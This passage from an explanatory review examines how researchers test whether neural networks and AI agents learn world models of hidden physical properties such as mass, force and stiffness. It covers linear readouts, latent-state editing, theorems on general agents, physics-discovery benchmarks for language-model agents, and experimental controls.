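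Using fewer bins helped. In a simpler test with one-dimensional waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the unexplained variation by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2. Liu and colleagues then used exact coordinates instead of bins. This removed the need to learn a map, but small errors built up as the network fed its predictions back in, so the forecast planet could fall into the sun or fly away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the forecasts more stable. With the best noise level, exact coordinates gave better forecasts than bins.

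The network still didn't learn Newton's approach until the researchers limited how many past positions it received. With 100 earlier positions, a linear readout could recover the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the force readout rose to about 0.999 and the ellipse readout fell to about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, and the second Newtonian.

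The force readout is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(*t*)Δ*t*²

where **a** is the acceleration. A network with only two positions already has the first two terms on the right, so to predict well it has to supply the third. Its force can then be found by subtracting known positions from its prediction. The readout may be picking up this arithmetic relation, and Liu and colleagues didn't alter the internal force to see whether the prediction changed.

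Nothing in their simulations was hidden, either. Every sun had the same strength, so the planet's position alone determined its acceleration. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would give the planet's approximate velocity but not how strongly the sun was pulling it. The network would need at least a third position to infer the mass, so the restriction that produced the Newtonian network would prevent it from inferring a hidden source's strength.

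The Keplerian network also forecast more accurately, probably because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would cope better with situations unlike its training data. Adding a second sun would be a suitable test, because the planet would no longer follow an ellipse, but the total force on it would still be the sum of the forces from the two suns.

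### Training on the robot's own state

Liu and colleagues changed the inputs. Another option is to add the physical quantities to the training targets, which Tan and colleagues did with limited success. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had better results doing this with a robot's own position and movement in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*. They started from LeWorldModel, a JEPA that predicts the embedding of the next image from the current one and the robot's action. Readouts partly recovered the positions of the robot's joints, but almost nothing about its gripper's orientation.

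Yan and colleagues also trained the network to output the robot's state from each embedding and the change in its joint angles from each pair of embeddings. After training, they discarded the extra parts this required. The correlation between the gripper's true direction and a linear readout of that direction rose to 0.94.

Planning also improved with the new embeddings. After brief training, a small planner that used them reached 95.0% of its goals in a simulated block task, compared with 80.7% for one that used the original embeddings. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate across three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%. Forecast errors 30 steps ahead fell by 67% in the block task, but each network's error is measured on its own embeddings, so part of the drop may come from the new embeddings being easier to predict.

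An experiment with one target removed at a time shows that better readouts didn't explain the better planning.

| Training targets | State readout | Change readout | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next embedding only | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7% |
| Plus robot's state | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3% |
| Plus change in joint angles | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3% |
| Plus both | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0% |

The readout scores are average correlations. The network trained on the robot's state had much better state readouts than the original, but the planner did no better with it. The network trained on changes had worse readouts of both kinds, yet nearly matched the full version in planning. So training targets can improve both readouts and planning, but readout scores are a poor guide to which targets will help planning.

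These quantities also differ from a hidden mass because a camera can see how a robot's arm is bent, and the robot's sensors supply the correct values for training. To use the same method for an object's mass, researchers would need to know the mass during training, as Tan and colleagues did in their simulator.

### Physical information inside video generators

Video generators are not trained to predict physical quantities, and their output often breaks the laws of physics. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) looked for physical information inside three *diffusion models*, which create a video by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. To examine a model's response to a real video, they ran this process backwards, from the video to noise, and recorded the model's internal states along the way.

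Linear readouts of these states often distinguished possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. Readouts from the best model, WAN-1.3B, averaged 81.3% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 71.4% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Readouts of the compressed videos that the diffusion models take as input did no better than chance, so the models' processing had made the information readable. In simulated videos of a thrown ball, readouts recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting velocity with an *R*² of 0.88 or more. Both are visible in the video, so this result doesn't show whether the models infer hidden properties such as mass.

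The researchers also tested which parts of a model affect its output. They added noise to one block (a processing stage) at a time, generated a video, and used the readouts to judge how plausible it was. In WAN-1.3B, plausibility was easiest to read at block 22 of 30, but noise had the largest effect at about blocks 3 to 5. Using the readouts alone to choose where to interfere with the model would therefore have led to the wrong place.

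However, noise damages everything a block carries, including colour and texture, and damage to an early block spreads through all the later ones. The experiment therefore shows that the video depends on a block, but not that it depends on the physical information in that block.

### When the readout does the work

A flexible readout may calculate the answer itself, as with the untrained networks that seemed to hold beliefs about gambling machines. For example, it could work out drag from an object's last two speeds even if the network never did. Researchers usually prefer linear readouts for this reason, but these can also mislead if the answer is already in the input.

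Applying the same kind of readout to the raw observations helps show what the network has added. In PokeWorld, linear readouts of the object's path in the raw images, finger motion, touch and actions scored 0.03 for mass and 0.20 for stiffness. The best world model's latent states scored 0.29 and 0.50, so the network had made both properties more linearly readable than they were in the observations.

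Another check is to compare the trained network with an untrained one. On recordings of a real robot, Tan and colleagues used a readout to recover the current contact force from a trained network, with an *R*² of 0.88. But an untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91, because force was one of those inputs and random processing had preserved it. When the researchers trained a network with the same inputs to predict embeddings but not force, the score fell to −0.16. Predicting force therefore kept the information readable, but the score of 0.88 isn't evidence that the network had inferred anything. For the force 0.4 seconds later, the trained network scored 0.47 and the untrained one 0.38, which is modest evidence of learning.

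A low score can also come from a measurement problem. When Esmati and colleagues ran WAN-1.3B backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 57%, although the model could still reconstruct the video from the result with only a mild loss of quality. The larger steps had taken the model through internal states it wouldn't normally enter.

Vafa and colleagues' more basic objection is that several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same network, and readouts can't show which one it uses. In Liu and colleagues' networks, for example, both the force and the ellipse were readable with an *R*² of at least about 0.9, whichever approach the network was supposed to have learned.

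### Changing the internal quantity

A stronger test is to alter the quantity inside the network and see how the forecast changes. For example, a researcher could take an episode with a light object, edit the latent state so that it records twice the mass, and have the network forecast the effect of a push. If the network uses the mass, the forecast change in velocity should be half as large. The researcher can check the rest of the forecast by running the simulator with the heavier object. Making a random change of the same size to the latent state would show whether any disturbance has a similar effect. The experiments on belief states in transformers used this kind of editing, but with abstract sequences. Tan and colleagues varied the true mass and supplied mass values to new forecasting parts, but didn't edit the mass recorded in the networks themselves.

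To edit mass alone, the researcher has to know how the latent state combines it with other quantities. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, the first equal to mass plus position and the second equal to position. A readout recovers mass by subtracting the second number from the first. The correct edit changes only the first number, which changes the mass and leaves the position as it was. Adding 1 to the first number and subtracting 1 from the second would raise the mass by 2, but it would also move the object by −1.

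*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mixing in JEPAs. Earlier theory shows that, under certain assumptions, a JEPA recovers the variables of its world only up to a linear mixture. A linear readout trained on labelled examples can undo the mixture, but changing one of the network's numbers may alter several physical quantities. In the paper's example, a robot that tries to move a cup by changing one number may also move a nearby knife.

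Their method separates the variables without labels by using which parts of the observations each one affects. It works if no two variables affect exactly the same parts. In PokeWorld, mass, drag and stiffness fail this condition when each observation is a single image, because none of them affects any part of the image. The method would need observations that span several moments, where the three properties could have different effects.

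Even a correct edit can fail to change the forecast of a network that uses mass. The network may store a second copy of the mass elsewhere, or recompute it from earlier frames, which a transformer can still access. The researcher would then have to change every copy, or edit the latent states for all earlier steps as well.

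## Does success show that an agent has a world model?

Researchers who can't look inside an agent have to judge it by its answers. The argument from good answers to a world model has three steps:

1. No agent can solve the task without information about the hidden quantity.
2. An agent that solves the task therefore carries this information, which it gathered from past motion.
3. An agent that uses the information to guide predictions or actions in many new situations has a world model.

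The argument is reasonable, but each step depends on conditions that many tests don't meet.

### Solving the task without the hidden quantity

The first step often fails because of shortcuts, such as the clues in ComPhy's questions. An agent may also succeed by correcting errors as they appear, like the humanoid that pushes a heavy box harder once it lags behind. Sometimes one action works whatever the hidden value is. A robot that grips every cup firmly enough to hold the heaviest doesn't need to know what any cup weighs, provided none break.

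A good test therefore needs situations that look the same but require different actions. If the same action is best in all the situations that look alike, an agent can score perfectly without inferring the hidden quantity. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) works out when situations that fit the same observations have no best action in common, and how much an agent must then lose compared with one that sees everything.

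*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) introduces ForkWorld, a small test with such a conflict. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork and has to reach the upper or lower end, as instructed. In half the test episodes the controls are reversed, so "up" moves the agent down, and nothing in view shows this. An agent that always responds to the same instruction in the same way succeeds half the time. A score well above 50% therefore requires information about the controls, much as choosing the right push for two identical-looking balls requires information about their masses.

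### Carrying information from past motion

The agent can get this information only by entering one arm of the fork and seeing which way it moves. An agent without memory reached its goal in 19% of episodes, while three with memory did so in 75% to 88%. When the agents first arrived at the fork, a linear readout of their internal states could not identify how the controls worked. After they tried an arm and came back, the readout was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

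Yamin and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently successful agent must have memory of this kind. Suppose a light ball and a heavy ball look the same but require different pushes. The theorem measures how much the agent's memory differs between the two cases when it reaches the ball, on a scale from 0 (the same distribution of memories) to 1 (no overlap). The difference is at least

1 − η₁ − η₂, where η = ε/(ργ*ᵗg*)

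for each ball. Here ε is how far the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible, ρ is the lowest probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the ball, γ*ᵗ* is the discount on rewards at that time, and *g* is how much more the right push is worth than a wrong one. If the agent falls short by 1 point, the right push is worth 10 points more, the agent always reaches the ball and discounting is negligible, each η is 0.1 and the difference is at least 0.8. Somebody who saw only the agent's memory could then tell the balls apart at least 90% of the time. If the agent falls short by 5 points, the theorem guarantees nothing.

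This theorem requires near-optimal performance for every goal and every hidden value. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a similar result for average performance. Suppose two histories end with the same picture, but the next push will topple a block 90% of the time after one history and 10% after the other. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet the same way, so it wins 50% of its bets on average, while an agent that remembered the difference would win 90%.

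An agent can also store the information outside itself. A robot that weighs each ball once and puts the heavy ones on the left can later tell them apart by position. The two theorems don't apply at that later stage, because the heavy and light balls no longer look alike to the robot.

So the second step is sound when the test requires different actions and the agent scores well enough. But the memory this guarantees can be very small. An agent choosing between two pushes needs to remember only one bit, which need not be part of any model of how balls move.

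### An agent that turns angles into labels

Imagine a ball fixed to the middle of the table. It is light, medium or heavy, and attracts test particles with a strength *S* of 1, 2 or 4. The experimenter always launches the test particle at a speed *v* of 2, aimed to pass the ball at a distance *b* of 2. With an inverse-square pull, the path bends by an angle θ, where

tan(θ/2) = *S*/(*bv*²)

The light ball bends the path by 14°, the medium one by 28° and the heavy one by 53°. An agent that contains only a three-line table matching these angles to the labels "light", "medium" and "heavy" would get every answer right. The first two steps of the argument would hold, because the agent would get information about the hidden mass from motion and use it to answer. But the table contains no information about speed, distance or how anything moves.

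A few more questions would expose it.

| Question | Correct answer | Three-line agent |
|---|---|---|
| A particle launched at speed 4 bends by 14°. How heavy is the ball? | Heavy | Light |
| A particle aimed to pass at distance 4 bends by 14°. How heavy is the ball? | Medium | Light |
| The usual launch bends by 40°. How heavy is the ball? | Between medium and heavy | Medium, the nearest entry |
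| The usual launch bends by 28°. How far would a particle launched at speed 4 bend? | 7° | No answer |
| Where would the particle go if somebody removed the ball? | Straight ahead | No answer |

At speed 4 the agent confidently calls the heaviest ball the lightest, because it has no record that its table applies only to one speed. People who judge the faster ball lighter after a collision may be relying on a similar shortcut, which works for many collisions but not all.

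A designer could extend the table to ten speeds and ten distances, which makes 100 possible launches. To identify which of the three masses is present after any launch, the agent needs 300 entries, one for each combination of launch and mass. If the agent must also watch one launch and predict the bend of another, a table that goes directly from the first launch and its angle to the second launch's angle needs 100 × 3 × 100 = 30,000 entries. If the agent first looks up the mass and then looks up how that mass bends the second path, it needs only 600 entries, 300 for each step.

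Unlike the direct table, the 600-entry agent uses one internal quantity to answer many questions. Researchers could test for such a quantity by training an agent on pairs of slow launches and pairs of fast launches, then asking it to predict a fast launch from a slow one. An agent that stores the mass will have learned both to infer it from a slow launch and to use it to predict a fast one, while a direct table has no entry for that pair.

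The 600-entry agent has a world model by the definition used so far, but a narrow one that would fail with two attracting balls. The third step of the argument should therefore specify the range of situations in which the model works. Success on new combinations of launches is evidence of a model that works for such launches, but not of one that would work with a second source or a different force.

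Researchers disagree about how much a world model must do. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, which hidden variables matter for control and what remains uncertain. The three-line agent does none of these. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require less. They say a network has a world model if a simple function can turn its internal state into a simplified state of the world, even if the network can't predict the effects of actions. They exclude representations that follow trivially from the data or the task, as a mass label does in an agent trained to output mass labels. They also don't accept perfect accuracy as proof, because a program could predict every tic-tac-toe position from a lookup table of moves.

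### The theorem about general agents

Success can be stronger evidence of a world model when it covers a wide enough range of goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve many multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to actions. They define a world model as an estimate of the transition function, which gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.

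The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. An estimate of *P* recovered from its behaviour then satisfies

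|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If *P* is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals with 101 subgoals and 0.02 for goals with 1,001.

To see how a researcher could extract the estimate, suppose a certain push topples a block with probability 0.7.

1. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can push the block ten times and have it fall at most *r* times, or push it ten times and have it fall more than *r* times.
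2. The agent must commit to one of these with its first action, for example by pressing a left or right button.
3. The researcher repeats the question for different values of *r*. When *r* is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so a perfect agent chooses it. When *r* is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches.
4. A switch at 7 means that *P* is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

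In this procedure, the researcher never sees the block fall and gets all the information from the agent's choices. The same method works for every state and action. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model's average error still decreased as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

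The theorem requires multi-step goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent pursues only immediate results, its behavior need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities, even if the agent is perfect. To topple a block with one push, an agent only needs to know which push works best, not how often it works. Most tests of hidden mass are closer to this case than to the long goals in the theorem, because they require only one label or prediction.

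The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense, meaning only that a researcher could work out the transition function from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses such a model to plan. A lookup table that met every goal would contain a world model in this sense, although Li and colleagues would not count a lookup table as a model.

The theorem doesn't directly cover hidden properties. Its agents see the full state, so if mass is part of the state, they see it. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable, but no push turns a light ball into a heavy one. Researchers could treat each ball as a separate environment, but an agent that always faces the same ball can learn in training what each push does, without ever having to infer the ball's mass from recent motion.

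### Partial observability and random choices

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Santiago Cifuentes, removes two of these assumptions by allowing the agent to choose at random and to see only part of the state.

If the agent's choices are random, the researcher looks for the value of *r* at which the agent's more likely choice changes. The failure rate δ must be below ½. Otherwise an agent could meet the standard by tossing a coin for every either-or goal, since a coin picks the better option half the time. For a fixed δ below ½, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

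The extension to partial observability holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which makes it more surprising. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the block and push it as many times as the goal requires. Seeing the block gives no advantage, since each push topples it with the same probability. The agent needs knowledge only for its first choice, between "at most *r*" and "more than *r*". To choose well, it must know roughly how often the push works. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false.

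The proof is therefore about the rules of the environment rather than inference from motion. The agent makes its revealing choice before anything moves, so the choice can only reflect what it already knew. An agent could satisfy the theorem without updating a belief about a hidden mass.

The most important caveat is that the goals refer to real states, including ones the agent can't see, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result may not hold if the goals refer only to observations. For example, if every state produces the same observation, nothing the agent does affects what it sees, so it can be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Researchers don't yet know which probabilities they could recover in less extreme cases.

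Most hidden-property tests have goals of this second kind, such as predicting where a visible ball will go. The pair of balls with masses of 1 and 3 kilograms collides in the same way as the pair with masses of 10 and 30. If the agent can only watch, every goal about their visible motion has the same solution for both pairs, so the agent can succeed perfectly without knowing which pair it is watching. It would need to know if the goal depended on how a known push affects the balls.

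Success therefore shows knowledge of a hidden property only to the extent that the property visibly affects the result of some available action and some goal depends on that effect. A goal about the hidden state itself, such as naming the masses in kilograms, would reward an agent for knowing which masses are common in training.

Nayebi starts from the visible consequences and asks what an agent must know to bet well on future observations. Simple bets reveal little about this. In the attractor example, an agent that gives the source a probability of 0.60 of being at position 2 makes the same guess as one that gives it 0.97. The researcher can tell them apart by offering a choice between betting on position 2 and taking a lottery with a known chance of the same prize. With ten lotteries of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the first agent prefers its own bet to six of them, and the second prefers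 it to all ten. The share of lotteries an agent turns down is roughly the probability it assigns to position 2.

An agent could know these probabilities exactly without knowing their cause. Suppose a push from the left topples half of all blocks, and so does a push from the right. If this happens because half the blocks are light, a block that stayed standing after the left push would also have stayed standing after the right one. If it happens because of random gusts of wind, that block might have fallen. The probabilities for a single push are the same in both cases, so knowing them doesn't reveal whether a hidden mass is responsible. Nayebi proves in general that knowing the probable result of each action isn't enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A second push on the same block would help to distinguish the effect of mass from that of wind.

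### What failure shows

Failure is even weaker evidence that an agent lacks a world model than success is that it has one. In ForkWorld, Yamin and colleagues told one agent with recurrent memory exactly how the controls worked, and it still failed in 22% of episodes. Yet a decoder fitted to its internal state correctly predicted the result of every move at the fork, so the agent had the information it needed but didn't act on it reliably.

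The agent without memory scored only 19%, though it could have scored 50% without remembering anything by always picking one arm. Yamin and colleagues explain that its training pushed it towards opposite actions in situations that looked the same, so it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out.

Agents that run experiments can fail in more ways. In DiscoverPhysics, Wiemann and colleagues traced some failures to agents never considering the right kind of law and others to poorly designed experiments. An agent may also find the right law but make a mistake in the code that turns it into predictions.

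The free-exploration test by Yang and colleagues shows how much the same model's score can depend on the test conditions. Each of its 14 altered worlds changes one law of physics, and a model must identify the law and support it with experiments. Without being told to look for a law, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each world, its success rate rose to 28.6%. When they stopped it from building tools, the rate fell to 4.8%. Each difference is only about five runs out of 42, so these are rough estimates.

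GPT-6 Astra still stopped after about 40 turns when the limit was raised from 100 to 500. In one world, a red ball stops whenever somebody pushes an object and starts again after a delay. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball restart and continued with its original plan. This failure shows that the model didn't investigate, but not whether it could have worked out the law.

### Controls that strengthen either inference

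The first six controls below make success more informative, and the rest help to explain failure.

- **Remove the evidence.** Run the test without the motion that reveals the hidden property. If the score stays the same, the agent is using something else.
- **Match the final view.** Use pairs of scenes that look identical when the agent must act but require different actions. Only information from earlier can then improve its score.
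- **Change the launch and the question together.** Test combinations of speed, distance and question that never occurred together in training. A table of angles and labels fails here, while a stored mass can serve all of them.
- **Offer bets at several odds.** A correct guess doesn't show whether the agent was nearly certain or barely preferred that answer.
- **Include scenes with nothing hidden.** An agent that always reports an unseen cause would find every real one. In an ordinary world without altered laws, Yang and colleagues' judge rejected 36% of the reports for inventing a new law or making unsupported claims about ordinary physics.
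- **Alter the property inside the agent where possible.** If the forecast changes as the laws of motion require, the agent is using the quantity. Decoding the quantity alone can't show this, as PokeWorld's drag results illustrate, and retraining the network, as in the orbit experiments, may change what it holds.
- **Compare with an ideal reasoner.** Give the ideal reasoner the same observations and find its best possible score. Otherwise an agent may lose points for failing to know something that the motion doesn't reveal.
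- **Tell the agent the hidden value.** If it still fails, the problem lies in prediction, planning or execution, and the test says little about its ability to infer the value.
- **Add hints one at a time.** If it is enough to say that something may be hidden, the agent could do the inference but hadn't considered the possibility.
- **Supply good experiments.** Give the agent data from well-chosen experiments and ask for the explanation. Success here, after failure with its own experiments, points to poor choices of what to test.
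- **Score the parts separately.** Grade the stated law, the evidence for it and the predictions on their own, and run the stated law with code that the researchers have checked. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs in Yang and colleagues' test, but scored zero overall because none of its reports had adequate experimental support.
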